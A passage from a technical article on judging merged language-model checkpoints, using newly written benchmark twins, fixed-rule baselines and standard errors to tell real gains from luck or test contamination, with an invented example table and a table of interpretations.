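A team choosing a merge can mostly avoid this problem by not comparing the merge with its own old score. It should run the merge, its parents (the checkpoints that went into it) and the fixed-rule baseline on the same new questions, so that any extra difficulty affects them all. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items in each test:

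| Model | Public benchmark | Newly written twin |
|---|---|---|
| Best parent | 71.2 | 63.5 |
| Fixed-rule merge | 70.6 | 63.9 |
| Searched merge | 72.4 | 64.1 |

The searched merge scores 8.3 points lower on the twin, but the fixed-rule merge also drops by 6.7 points, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the search. The searched merge's lead over the fixed-rule merge is more informative, and it shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2. If the two merges disagree on 4% of items, the standard error is 0.63 points for each lead and 0.89 for the change in the lead. The lead shrinks by 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be chance. The 0.2-point lead matters most for the release decision, and it gives no good reason to prefer the searched merge.

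This comparison can show that a gain is real even if every candidate is contaminated, but it doesn't measure the contamination they share. To measure that, the team can add a checkpoint from before the annealing phase. If the late models' scores drop much more on the twin than this checkpoint's score does, test questions may have leaked into the annealing data. Alternatively, the late models may have learned the old test's format, or the twin's harder questions may affect weaker and stronger models differently. Rewriting a second, less circulated benchmark in the same way helps separate these explanations, as Beyond-AIME did for AIME.

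The twin also has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement and easy enough that the models solve some of it. If all three models score 98% or 2%, equal scores mean very little.

### Reading the pattern of gains

Soofi S has the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano but different training data. It scored 1.6 points higher on HumanEval and 2.7 higher on MBPP, but 7.1 points lower on LBPP, whose makers designed it with contamination in mind. If the models' results differ on 20% of LBPP's 161 problems, the difference in their scores has a standard error of 3.5 points, about half the deficit. The small leads may be luck. The deficit may reflect contamination, a closer fit to the older tests, or a real weakness on harder problems, and scores on these three tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

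In the table below, "yes" means the winner clearly leads the fixed-rule merge, and "no" means a test large enough to detect the original lead finds little or none of it. A nonsignificant result from a small test counts as neither. The newly written test is designed to match the selection benchmarks. Contamination can create a lead only if the winner had more exposure to the leaked items, or retained more from them, than the baseline.

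| Selection set | Confirmation set | Transfer set | Newly written twin | Most likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Luck | A real gain much smaller than the original lead |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Narrow fit to the benchmark's format or task | A real gain in a skill that the transfer set doesn't test |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Contamination of the selection benchmarks | Narrow fit to details that the twin doesn't reproduce, such as errors in the answer key |
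| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Contamination of both groups of benchmarks | A real gain that the twin misses because it is too easy or too hard |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Real improvement | Training data that also resemble the new questions |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous: probably a real gain | An unlucky confirmation set, or one that differs from the selection set |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Ambiguous: luck on the selection set and contamination of the transfer set | A real gain in a skill that only the transfer set tests |
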